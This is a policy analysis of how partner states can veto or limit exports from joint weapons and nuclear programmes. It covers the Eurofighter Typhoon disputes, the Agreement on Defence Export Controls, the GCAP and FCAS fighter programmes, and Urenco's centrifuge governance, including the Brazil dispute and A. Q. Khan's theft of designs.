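The British government's case rests largely on the 20,000 jobs it said the Turkish deal would sustain across the country. LBC, a British broadcaster, reported Downing Street's claim that the deal had saved the Warton production line, and that the programme directly supported nearly 6,000 jobs at Warton and the nearby Samlesbury plant. If the claim about Warton is right, a longer German refusal could have ended final assembly in Britain.

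These figures describe the value of a sale that went ahead, and they come from the government that announced it. They are not estimates of what a three-month delay cost. The Saudi block lasted more than five years and may have cost much more, though the amount is hard to estimate. RAND mentioned hopes of 100 or more replacement orders for the Typhoon, from before the Turkish and Saudi prospects dimmed. It also listed India, South Korea, Finland, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland among the countries that had declined to buy the aircraft, so some prospective orders might not have become real ones.

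German industry also loses money and a good deal of work when Germany blocks the sale of 48 aircraft, because it makes 29 per cent of the airframe components and 30 per cent of the engine. This makes it less likely that Germany objected merely to look principled at its partners' expense. However, Britain loses more on a sale that it leads, and British workers cannot vote in the German elections that may decide the matter.

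The best defence of the veto is that a state should be able to refuse to help arm a government whose conduct it finds intolerable. By that standard, Germany's veto on sales to Saudi Arabia worked, because Britain could not secure its new order while Germany objected. Germany could also reconsider when it thought the situation had changed, which would have been harder under a permanent ban in the programme's founding texts.

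The veto on new aircraft is less likely to have reduced the bombing of Yemen. Turkey will wait more than four years for its first new jet. On a similar schedule, a Saudi order signed at the end of 2018 would have produced its first aircraft in about 2023, after the truce of April 2022 had stopped most of the fighting. Saudi Arabia also already had 72 Typhoons. The blocked Meteor missiles are designed to hit aircraft, so they would have made little difference on the ground.

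This matters to anyone who defends the veto by its results, but it does not defeat the moral argument, because a government can reasonably refuse to take part in something it cannot prevent. Stopping spare parts and bombs for the existing fleet would have affected the war sooner than stopping new jets, but it would have broken commitments to a customer that had already paid for its aircraft.

### A treaty that narrows the grounds for objection

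The Agreement on Defence Export Controls, which France, Germany and Spain signed in September 2021, makes it harder for the parties to block one another's sales. It took effect in June 2022, and Britain joined in December 2025. The treaty's main rule resembles an earlier Franco-German understanding on joint weapons programmes, which the German newspaper taz has published.

Article 1 of the treaty *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (UK government, 2025) requires a state that wants to export a jointly built weapon to tell its partners well before formal negotiations begin. The partners may oppose the sale only in "exceptional situations" in which it compromises their direct interests or national security. A state that intends to object must say so within two months of learning of the proposed sale. The states then hold high-level consultations immediately, and the objector must make every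 effort to suggest an alternative.

Suppose Britain tells Germany and Spain on 1 March that it wants to sell Typhoons to a new customer. Germany has until 1 May to object. If it does, ministers or senior officials from the three countries meet, and Germany might suggest a smaller order or a version without certain weapons. This process would spare Britain from negotiating for two years before learning that a partner will refuse.

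The treaty's two-month limit applies to announcing an objection, not to settling it, and no rule treats silence as consent. Article 1 also makes no provision for a crisis that begins after the two months. İmamoğlu's arrest, for example, came when Turkey had already been seeking Typhoons for years.

The treaty also does not define "direct interests" or provide a court or arbitrator to decide whether an objection meets the test. A permanent body can discuss differences, but it cannot grant a German licence. If Germany insisted after the consultations that a sale compromised its interests, Britain could complain that Germany had broken the treaty, but it still could not get the centre fuselage without the licence.

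Even so, the test would probably have made both German refusals harder to justify. Germany could have argued that a conflict between Turkey and Greece, two of its allies, would harm its direct interests. That argument would have been harder to make about İmamoğlu's arrest. Khashoggi's murder was a grave crime but did not obviously threaten German security, so Germany would have had to interpret its interests broadly. It never had to make these arguments to Britain under the treaty, because Britain joined only after both disputes had ended.

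The treaty therefore mainly restricts moral objections. A government that objects only because it thinks a buyer is too repressive now has to explain why the sale harms its own country. The preamble still recognises each state's "national political principles" on exports, and the parties keep their obligations under the international Arms Trade Treaty.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report* describes the obligation more softly, as "an expectation" that the treaty's members will consider joint exports favourably. Britain will still assess every application against its own criteria. The UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026) says that Article 1 can cover existing programmes set up by memoranda of understanding. The Typhoon fits this description, although in Britain the defence ministry confirms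 which programmes qualify.

Article 2 applies the same test to projects between companies. Governments must first agree that a project qualifies, and the companies then apply for licences under the easier rules. The state that the finished weapon is shipped from still decides on the final export.

### How the 20 per cent threshold works

Many weapons contain foreign parts without being joint projects. A French manufacturer might buy a power supply in Britain and an antenna in Germany, and either country could then hold up the whole system over a small component. Under Article 3 of the treaty, a party whose components make up less than 20 per cent of the system's value, the de minimis threshold, must license them without delay, unless the sale compromises its direct interests or national security.

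Suppose a French company sells an air defence radar to a country outside the treaty, and British parts account for 15 per cent of the sale price and German parts for 25 per cent. Because its share is only 15 per cent, Britain must issue its licence without delay, except in an exceptional case. Germany's larger share allows it to examine the sale in the ordinary way and refuse it under its own law. The treaty counts each party's share separately, so the combined foreign share of 40 per cent does not affect either decision.

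The calculation is harder when suppliers have their own suppliers. If a direct supplier provides more than 2 per cent of the system's value, the French company must look at what that supplier bought from the other parties. The UK government's *Guidance for Certificate of Integration* (2026) includes an example. The system's value also excludes training, maintenance, repairs and spare parts, so a contract price can be misleading. Either adjustment can change who has to give quick approval.

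| The 100-million-euro sale | British share | German share | Who must license without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts come from the country that supplied them | 15% | 25% | Britain |
| One German supplier provided all the German parts, but bought 6 million euros' worth of them in Britain | 21% | 19% | Germany |
| 30 million euros of the price is for training and spare parts, so the system itself is worth 70 million | 21.4% | 35.7% | Neither |

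The text is inconsistent about a share of exactly 20 per cent. Article 3 requires the share to be below the threshold, but the annex that applies it covers any share that "does not exceed" the threshold.

When a state's parts fall under the threshold, the state that exports the finished system is solely responsible for checking that the sale complies with the parties' international and European commitments. In the example, France would decide whether the buyer was likely to misuse the radar, and Britain would normally accept its judgement. Britain could not ask for the usual certificate naming the final user, but it could ask for one confirming that the French company would build the parts into the radar.

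In September 2026, Britain put the rule into practice with a general licence, announced in the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026). Registered companies can send qualifying parts to France, Germany and Spain without applying for a separate licence each time. But the licence excludes certain final destinations, so Britain can still rule out some customers in advance, however small its share.

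The threshold would not have helped Britain to sell Typhoons. It does not apply to joint programmes under Article 1, and Germany's share of the aircraft is well above 20 per cent in any case. The treaty also excludes some goods from the threshold whatever their value, including machine guns, bombs, complete missiles, and engines and complete airframes for crewed combat aircraft. The parties were evidently willing to give up control over parts such as cables and displays, but not over weapons or their essential components.

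### Italy remains outside

Italy is the only one of the Typhoon's four partners that is not a party to the treaty and has not accepted its new limits on objections. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, lists only France, Germany, Spain and Britain, and the British licensing notice of September 2026 names the same four.

Italy has as much practical power as Germany to block a Typhoon export because it makes the left wing and a fifth of the engine. If it objected to a sale, the treaty would not require it to show that its direct interests were at stake, reply within two months or suggest an alternative. The programme memoranda and Italian export law would govern the dispute, as they did before Britain joined the treaty. Italy could realistically refuse a sale, since it was one of the countries that restricted arms exports to Turkey over Syria.

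The 20 per cent threshold does not cover Italian parts either. If the radar in the example contained an Italian component worth 1 million euros, or 1 per cent of the sale, Italy could hold up the export, even though Britain would be obliged to approve parts worth 15 times as much. A French company might then prefer a British or Spanish supplier, which gives Italian industry a reason to want its government to join.

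Accession is open to members of the European Union, so Italy could join if all the parties that have completed ratification agreed. It could later leave with six months' notice, as any party can. A state that leaves must still apply the treaty to licences that companies requested before its departure took effect, so it could not block a sale already under review by withdrawing. Britain and Italy have agreed a separate export clause with Japan for GCAP, the fighter that the three countries are building to succeed the Typhoon.

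## GCAP and FCAS, two fighter programmes after Eurofighter

The four countries behind the Typhoon split up when they planned its successor. Britain and Italy joined Japan in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to put a new fighter into service in 2035. Germany and Spain joined France in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was to combine a fighter with drones and a network linking them.

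GCAP's founding treaty encourages exports but lets each partner refuse one. The FCAS partners had already limited their export objections through the Agreement on Defence Export Controls. Even so, France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter in June 2026, and Germany began asking about joining GCAP.

### One agency and three sets of national rules

Britain, Italy and Japan signed the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. It creates an intergovernmental organisation made up of a steering committee and an agency. The committee, in which each state has the same number of representatives, takes the main decisions. The agency manages the programme and signs contracts with the companies.

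The agency's headquarters is in Britain, but British law doesn't have the special role that French law has at ITER. Under Article 11, the agency must comply with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party", so it has to satisfy three national systems at once. Where they differ only in strictness, it can follow the strictest. The convention has no method for reconciling conflicting rules and nothing like CERN's findings of equivalence, so the partners would have to negotiate a solution or change their own rules.

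Article 12 makes the agency responsible for coordinating airworthiness work "in support of national regulations and requirements". The national authorities therefore keep the final decision on whether their own aircraft may fly, as they do for the Typhoon. The British and Italian authorities have recognised each other's work since 2016, but that recognition did not include Japan.

The agency can also sign contracts for something that only one or two partners want. If Japan wants to fit a missile that the others do not use, it does not have to persuade them to adopt it. This option is less useful for a feature that changes the whole airframe, such as the ability to land on an aircraft carrier.

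The organisation has broad immunities, but they do not override export controls. Article 35 exempts its official goods from import and export restrictions but does not require any state to allow a transfer contrary to its arms control laws. An Italian component going to a British factory can still need an Italian licence. Under Article 5, the partners must support such transfers among themselves, but only as far as their laws and security interests allow.

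### What Article 50 changes

Article 50 covers sales to outsiders. When one partner intends to export something generated by the programme, the others must support it "to the maximum extent possible". But each partner must also act in accordance with its "legal obligations and regulations", and may consider the direct interests of its national security. If a partner has concerns, all three must begin high-level consultations without undue delay and look for a solution.

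The main change from the Typhoon is that a GCAP partner has promised to help with the others' exports and needs a reason not to, whereas a Typhoon partner can simply refuse. If Italy disliked a British customer but had no legal or security objection, Britain could accuse it of breaking the convention. That might matter to Italy, which will want British support for its own sales.

A state can still refuse because it writes the laws that limit its own duty. The convention does not stop a partner from tightening its export rules after the programme has begun, or from interpreting its security interests broadly. Article 57 leaves any dispute to consultation, with no arbitrator to decide whether the objection was justified.

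Article 50 is also looser than the Agreement on Defence Export Controls, which allows objections only in exceptional situations and within two months. Under Article 50, "concerns" are enough to begin consultations, which have no deadline. The duty covers only items and information generated within or through GCAP. A partner that contributes an older national technology could argue that exporting that technology falls outside the article.

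Article 51 requires a common mechanism for facilitating exports, which the agency will run to the extent that national laws permit. This could be more useful than the general promise because it could, for example, give the partners an agreed list of acceptable customers or a deadline for responding to a proposed sale. The convention leaves all such details to a further arrangement between the governments.

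The three governments would also follow different procedures in a dispute over a customer at war. A comparison by Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) found that Britain's parliament has no formal role before or after an individual export decision. Italy's parliament normally has none either, but the cabinet must hear its views before approving an otherwise prohibited export to a country fighting contrary to the self-defence principles of Article 51 of the UN Charter. Japan's rule for GCAP is stricter and allows no exceptions.

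### How Japan opened the way for exports

For decades, Japan allowed almost no exports of lethal weapons. When it planned its new fighter in 2022, it assumed it would not need to export finished aircraft directly. Such a restriction would have made Japan an awkward partner, because Britain and Italy wanted exports, which spread the cost of development over more aircraft.

The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Cabinet Decision on direct transfer of finished products of the GCAP* explains why the government changed its mind about exports in March 2024. It wanted to contribute "on an equal basis with the UK and Italy" so that the aircraft would meet Japan's military requirements. If Japan could not export the aircraft, it would have had less to offer when the three countries negotiated the design. The argument is plausible, but the government also had to justify the change to a reluctant coalition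 partner.

That partner was Komeito, a party with pacifist roots. CISTEC's *防衛装備移転三原則の運用指針を改正* (2024), an account by a Japanese body that advises on export controls, attributes the compromise to Komeito's caution about lethal exports and the country's need for the fighter. The government created an exception for GCAP alone, with three conditions:

- The buyer must have an agreement with Japan that requires it to use the equipment consistently with the UN Charter. Fifteen countries had one at the time.
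- The buyer must not be a country where, in the Japanese government's judgement, combat is taking place as part of an armed conflict.
- The cabinet must approve each sale separately, after four ministers have considered it in the National Security Council.

Komeito later left the government, and the new coalition loosened the export rules much further. Before April 2026, Japan generally limited exports of finished equipment to five categories: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) describes how the government abolished this limit, which allows it to approve sales of destroyers, submarines and other fighters. But the government kept the special conditions for GCAP, so the fighter, once an exception to a strict policy, is now subject to stricter conditions than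 the general policy imposes.

| Sale from Japan to a country outside the project, since April 2026 | Most finished weapons | GCAP fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer needs an agreement on use consistent with the UN Charter | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer is a country where combat is taking place | Only in special circumstances | Never |
| Who approves the sale | Four ministers in the National Security Council | The four ministers and the cabinet |

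The combat rule applies equally to an invader and to a country defending itself against invasion. The National Security Council's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2026) allow Japan to help a victim of aggression with equipment that does not count as arms, but not with GCAP fighters. The ban covers only finished products, so Japan could refuse new aircraft to a customer at war and still approve spare parts for the ones it has. Those parts may do more than new aircraft to keep the customer's air force fighting.

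By April 2026, 17 countries had the required agreement with Japan. They included Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not Saudi Arabia or Turkey, the customers in the two main Typhoon disputes. Japan could sign agreements with those two later, so they are not permanently excluded.

These rules are clearest for a jet that Japan itself exports. If Britain sold a jet containing Japanese parts, the sale would be a transfer to a third country. The guidelines normally require a government that receives Japanese equipment to ask Japan before passing it on. They relax this requirement for some parts and supply chains if the exporting country has adequate controls, but generally keep it for highly sensitive technology. A new fighter will probably contain a lot of such technology, so Japan may have a say over British sales as well as its own.

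Governments can change these guidelines without passing a law, and Japan may do so again soon. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reported in November that the government planned another revision by the end of the year to support research and development aimed at exports. The report does not mention the special conditions for GCAP. A buyer considering the fighter for the 2030s cannot assume that Japan's rules will stay the same, since they could become looser or stricter.

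### How the FCAS fighter ended

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Typhoons. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, was to lead the fighter's design, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. According to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up the joint fighter on the eve of the 2026 Berlin air show, where Dassault and Airbus had agreed to work together eight years earlier.

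The German government attributed the decision to the companies. An official told AFP that the two leaders agreed the companies would "not be able to come together" on a joint aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* cited disputes over control of the next phase and access to intellectual property, as well as the two sides' widely differing requirements.

Dassault had argued that it could not take responsibility for the aircraft without authority over the design and the choice of suppliers. Airbus insisted on the division of work that the governments had agreed. Both positions were reasonable. A fighter's parts depend on one another so closely that someone must be able to settle technical arguments, but Germany and Spain were helping to pay for the aircraft and did not want to be subcontractors on a French project.

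Merz had put more weight on military requirements earlier in 2026. France wanted a fighter that could carry its nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. Carrier landings require a stronger undercarriage and structure, and the ship's deck and lifts limit the aircraft's size and weight. Germany would have had to accept some of these compromises or pay for a separate version.

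Dassault and Merz each gave an explanation that suited them. Dassault blamed Airbus, and Merz blamed France's armed forces. By blaming both companies, the French and German governments could part ways without accusing each other, although governments had written the requirements, divided the work and controlled the money.

France's carrier and nuclear requirements cannot explain the timing, because both existed when the programme began, but they probably made the leadership dispute harder to settle. France relies on its fighters for part of its nuclear deterrent, so it had an unusually strong reason to keep control of the design and the knowledge needed to modify it. Germany's behaviour since the split also suggests that industrial control mattered. Defence minister Boris Pistorius has stressed that he wants a role for German industry in whatever project comes next, according to aero.de's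 *Pistorius* (2026).

Export policy seems to have played little part in the break. France and Germany had long disagreed about arms sales, but neither government blamed exports, and both had accepted the limits on objections years earlier. FCAS doesn't show whether those limits would have worked, because the fighter never had a customer.

The German official said that the "actual core" of FCAS, the network that links aircraft, drones and other equipment, would continue as a European system. Countries with different fighters can share a network if they agree on how the machines exchange data, which requires much less agreement than sharing an airframe.

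### The expert forum on autonomy

FCAS also raised the question of how much a machine should decide in combat. In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, founded a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in the programme. Its members included officials from the German defence and foreign ministries, engineers, ethicists and security researchers.

The forum mainly proposed building ethical and legal requirements into the system from the start of its design. People were to keep meaningful control over the use of force. Airbus specialists also applied a European Union checklist for trustworthy artificial intelligence to several planned uses. They found few difficulties with software that helps schedule maintenance but serious ones with software that identifies targets.

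Two governments could both endorse "meaningful control" by humans but disagree on how to turn it into requirements that engineers can test. If a drone identifies a vehicle as an air defence launcher, for example, the partners would have to decide what evidence the operator sees and how long the operator has to check it. They would also have to decide what a drone should do if it loses contact with its operator after receiving permission to attack.

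The forum could recommend such requirements but not adopt them. It was largely a German body, and France had its own defence ethics committee. In 2021, that committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. The two countries were therefore close on the general principle, which would have helped them negotiate a common specification.

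There is no public sign that France, Germany and Spain turned the forum's proposals into a shared requirement. The forum's effect may be larger than the public record shows, because military specifications are often secret and it may have influenced German officials or Airbus engineers informally. Its work is still relevant after the end of the fighter because autonomy matters most in the drones and the network. Of the two, the network is due to continue.

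### Germany asks about GCAP

*Burnham offers Merz cooperation on fighter jet development* (2026) reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the offer during a visit to Berlin in October 2026. On 2 November, Pistorius and his British counterpart, Wes Streeting, discussed Germany joining GCAP. dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026) reported that Pistorius wanted to know quickly whether all three partners were willing to admit Germany and on what conditions. Jiji Press's *U.K., German Defense Chiefs Discuss Japan-Linked Fighter Project* (2026) reported that Streeting was positive but said Britain would decide with Japan and Italy.

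Britain cannot admit a new member to GCAP on its own. Under Article 49 of the GCAP convention, the steering committee must agree unanimously before the agency can negotiate with a possible member, though exploratory talks can begin earlier. The three states must then agree unanimously to admit the new member.

German entry would bring the partners money and expertise but might cost them time. Lorenzo Mariani, the chief executive of Italy's Leonardo, mentioned all three in June, as Kington (2026) reported in *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*. Timing is especially important to Japan, which needs to replace its ageing F-2 fighters. *日仏伊「次期戦闘機開発」に独合流／「35年運用開始」は遅延必至* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, quoted a defence source who thought German entry would inevitably reduce Japan's influence. The Japanese cabinet had cited equal influence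 as the benefit when it loosened its export rules.

Italy's position was less clear. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni welcomed Germany's interest on 30 November, but her defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had reportedly proposed earlier that month that Germany become only an observer, like Canada (Jiji Press, *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP*, 2026). The convention does not define observers, so it gives them no vote and no right to the partners' support for exports.

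Britain had already adapted its licensing to countries' different degrees of involvement in GCAP. In September 2026, the Export Control Joint Unit updated a general licence for the programme that dates from August 2024. The licence allows British companies to send specified goods and technology to the partners and to approved "supply chain nations" when the programme requires it. For observer nations, it permits only limited, authorised activities.

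*Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) reported that a German defence ministry paper favoured building a fighter with Sweden and Spain over joining the British. *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (Prior, 2026) gave 2040 as the earliest date for a Swedish-German aircraft, five years after GCAP's target. Ulrich Schlie, a political scientist at the University of Bonn, considered GCAP Germany's best strategic option but thought it was coming too late, because the partners had already made important decisions. Germany planned to choose by the end of March 2027.

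### What a fourth partner would do to exports

If Germany joined, one more government could block a sale. Suppose each partner independently objected to one in ten of the others' proposed customers. With three partners, two other governments would have to approve each sale, and 81 per cent of proposed sales would go ahead. With four partners, three others would have to approve, and the figure would fall to 73 per cent.

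The actual effect could be smaller, because governments often object to the same customers. If Japan already refuses to supply a country at war, a German refusal changes nothing. Germany would make the most difference where it alone objected, as it did when it blocked Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey. But Germany might also order many aircraft itself, which would make the programme less dependent on exports.

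If Germany joined GCAP, two export treaties would also apply within the programme. Britain and Germany both belong to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls, so Germany might have to meet that agreement's stricter test before opposing a British sale. Italy and Japan do not belong to it, so their sales would have only the weaker protection of Article 50. The convention requires the common export mechanism to reflect applicable international agreements, but it does not specify how to handle one that binds only two of the partners.

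As an observer, Germany would have no vote, but any important German part would still need a German export licence. Germany's obligations to Britain might even be stronger, because as a mere supplier it might fall under the treaty's 20 per cent threshold and have to license most types of part without delay. If German companies supplied nothing, this problem would disappear, but Germany would lose much of its reason to take part.

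Amendments to the convention need unanimous consent, so Germany could block any of them once it is a member. The three partners therefore have the most influence over Germany before they admit it. They could make entry conditional on a deadline for objections, a list of customers acceptable to all four, or a promise to keep supplying parts after a sale has begun. A condition could not guarantee German licences in every case, but it would oblige Germany to explain its likely objections while the others could still refuse it entry.

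## Urenco and the control of uranium enrichment knowledge

The fighter partners argue mainly about who may buy a finished aircraft. The problem for Urenco, the company through which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium, is that knowledge of how to build its machines is more dangerous than any single shipment it sells.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily in a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a nuclear weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. Urenco raises the percentage with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Each machine raises it only slightly, so a plant links thousands together.

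The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 per cent, takes about 193 units if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. About 143 of these, or three-quarters, go into reaching 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel. Urenco's founders planned an initial capacity of 350,000 units a year, which could in principle have produced 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium annually, enough for dozens of bombs.

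Inspectors can weigh a shipment of fuel and follow it to a reactor, but they cannot track a centrifuge design this way. A state that has the design can build its own plant and stop depending on suppliers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn called getting the material "the hard part" of making a bomb. For decades, this difficulty seemed to limit the danger. Krass, Boskma and colleagues (1983) recalled in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that the older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, was so complex and costly that experts assumed only the richest industrial countries could use it. Centrifuge plants can be smaller, use far less electricity and are easier to hide.

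### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with centrifuges before they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, which took effect in July 1971. The UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) contains the treaty's text. The treaty provides for joint companies in which each country may hold an equal share, and it bars the three states from exploiting the process commercially in any other way.

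A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the companies and makes all its decisions by unanimous vote. It decides on any proposal to send the project's information, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries, so each government can veto these exports.

Managers make most of the commercial decisions. In December 1969, the British government told Parliament that the companies would decide whether to expand beyond the initial capacity, while the committee would supervise safeguards, security and agreements with other countries (Hansard, 1969). The separation is incomplete because the committee also approves the sites of major plants and can issue binding directives to the companies. However, a partner does not need the others' permission to buy fuel. The companies must do their best to meet every order from the three countries, and cannot refuse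 one if the customer's country provides any extra finance needed.

| Proposal | Does the treaty require all three governments to agree? |
|---|---|
| Urenco sells fuel to a German power station | No |
| Urenco sells fuel to Brazil | Yes |
| An American company gets a licence to use the technology | Yes |
| Urenco builds a major new plant | Yes, on the site |
| A shareholder sells its stake to an outsider | Yes, because this changes the company's composition |
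| Britain builds a non-commercial plant at home | Not expressly |

Article VI requires the three states to ensure, "jointly and separately", that nothing from the project helps a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. This applies to West Germany and the Netherlands as well as to states outside the project. The three states must also ensure that the joint companies do not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Almelo's wording does not rule out military reactors, so it is narrower than ITER's clause, which excludes every non-peaceful use. Article VII requires safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material.

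Any party to a dispute can take it to arbitration if talks fail, unless another party objects on security grounds. In a project built around secret technology, this exception could cover most serious disputes.

### The dispute over Brazil

In June 1975, West Germany agreed to help Brazil build up a nuclear industry. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium until Brazil could produce its own with a different German process. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) traces the history of the deal.

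Brazil had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had accepted inspections under a 1976 agreement with West Germany and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Dutch still worried about what would happen to the fuel after use, because spent fuel contains plutonium, which a state can separate by reprocessing and use in bombs. In April 1977, a Dutch peace institute argued in a paper kept by the Laka Foundation that the agency should at least control the storage of all plutonium in Brazil.

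Britain and West Germany were willing to accept less, and their wish to enlarge the plant at Almelo gave them a way to pressure the Dutch. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) noted that they could have claimed enormous damages if the Netherlands had refused the expansion. Some West German businessmen would have welcomed a refusal as an excuse to push the Dutch out of Urenco and build a plant at Gronau in West Germany.

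The Dutch government gave way in December 1977. It agreed that Brazil could store its plutonium under international rules if the agency had established any by 1985, when the first Urenco fuel would be due for reprocessing. Otherwise, the Urenco partners and Brazil would work out their own arrangement. Brazil accepted these terms in January 1978.

At about the start of February, the Dutch parliament approved the larger plant but demanded a firmer agreement on plutonium before deliveries began in 1981. Britain saw no reason to wait. In March, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told an MP who asked about blocking the export that there was "no need for a veto" because the safeguards were adequate (Hansard (1978)).

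Many of the Dutch objectors belonged to the Christian Democrats, the larger of the two governing parties. In June, prominent members urged the party's MPs to keep insisting that storage be arranged before delivery. De Beer's *Greep uit de politieke gebeurtenissen in Nederland gedurende het jaar 1978* records that the MPs nevertheless accepted the sale in a debate on 27 June, after late-night talks among the party's leaders. The threat of a cabinet crisis led even the dissidents to accept it. Parties with 81 of the 150 seats backed the sale, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power.

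#### The settlement of September 1978

The Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes on 1 September, which the Dutch treaty series published as Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). They agreed on three main conditions:

- The 1976 inspection agreement, including its ban on explosive uses, would cover the uranium and any nuclear material that Brazil produced from it.
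- Brazil would need West Germany's consent to re-export any of this material.
- Brazil would store plutonium from the fuel under an international scheme or, failing that, one agreed by all four governments.

Three days later, West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before consenting to any re-export of material from the Netherlands (Tractatenblad). Brazil therefore had to ask only West Germany for consent, but the Dutch could still veto the re-export of that material.

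The Dutch parliament gained little on plutonium. The September terms closely match those Brazil had accepted in January, as a British minister described them in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. The main addition was a statement by the Dutch ambassador that if there was still no international scheme at least two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would work together on a scheme of their own. They all understood that one scheme or the other would be ready in time, but no clause stopped deliveries in the meantime or settled what would happen if the governments could not agree.

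The treaty required unanimity for exports, so the Netherlands could formally have vetoed the sale to Brazil in the Joint Committee. The CIA nevertheless judged that the Dutch had little leverage, because Britain and West Germany were prepared to supply Brazil without them, even though this might destroy the consortium. Going ahead without Dutch consent would have been hard to reconcile with the treaty, which also did not let any member leave before July 1982. But to enforce its veto, the Netherlands would have had to risk its share of the business and its influence over its partners' future exports.

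Dutch influence in Urenco may have been worth keeping. In *Perceptions of Responsibility*, Voûte (2020) reconstructed the committee's work from unpublished Dutch foreign ministry records. One of the *Propositions* accompanying the dissertation is that Dutch policy in Urenco helped West Germany become a responsible nuclear exporter. West Germany's promise on re-exports fits this view, although Dutch records may make Dutch influence look larger than German records would.

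### The Khan theft

By the time the governments argued over Brazil, centrifuge designs had already left the Netherlands without any vote. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the Almelo plant within a week, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005).

Dutch officials who investigated the case concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. This probably included the 4M, a very advanced model at the time. The heavily cut version of their report that the Dutch parliament received in 1980 did not mention the 4M. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reported that the radio programme Argos revealed it in January 2005.

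Khan went on to run Pakistan's enrichment project and confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. Libya's first centrifuges, which it began buying in 1997, resembled Urenco's earliest model. A subcontractor's employee had therefore helped spread the technology to several countries that the Joint Committee would have been very unlikely to approve.

The committee's veto could not have stopped this, because it applied only to proposed transfers. Everyday protection of the secrets depended on national authorities. The partners' interim security agreement, in Tractatenblad (1970), had required each state to guard shared information as it guarded its own. Britain and West Germany had promised jointly with the Netherlands to keep the technology from states without nuclear weapons, but they had to rely on Dutch checks at a Dutch firm.

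The Netherlands' partners in Urenco relied on the Dutch to warn them of security breaches. In January 1980, the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Netherlands had waited four years to tell Britain about the breaches involving A. Q. Khan. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980).

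The Joint Committee agreed in June 1979 to review security procedures. That December, the home secretary, William Whitelaw, told MPs that "appropriate follow-up action" had been taken and that the committee was keeping the issue under close review (Hansard, 1979). The phrase is vague, so it is hard to tell whether subcontractors faced stricter checks. The committee had held power over security procedures since the treaty took effect, so the change seems to have been closer supervision under existing rules, which could not recover what Khan had already taken. Britain rejected Dalyell's suggestion of moving the plant out of the Netherlands, saying it was not "appropriate or feasible" (Hansard, 1980).

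### Centrifuges without their designs

When Urenco's technology spread to the United States and France, the partners let plants there use the centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement. The supplier builds and installs sealed machines. The plant's operator controls the flow of uranium and measures the results, but does not get the detailed designs or manufacturing methods.

The Treaty of Washington, signed in July 1992, set the terms between the three governments and the United States for a plant there (umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012)). The plant opened in New Mexico in 2010. The treaty also controlled information flowing back to Europe. In a parliamentary paper, the Dutch government explained that Urenco in Europe could receive classified information from the American plant only through a special procedure. A ban would have been unworkable because Urenco needed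 this information to run the plant properly.

France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff, which the four governments signed in July 2005. The French nuclear company Areva wanted to replace an old diffusion plant, and it became half-owner of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges. Areva's successor, Orano, holds that half today. Orano therefore has a say in how ETC is run, but its enrichment plant receives finished machines. The treaty forbids plants in France from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

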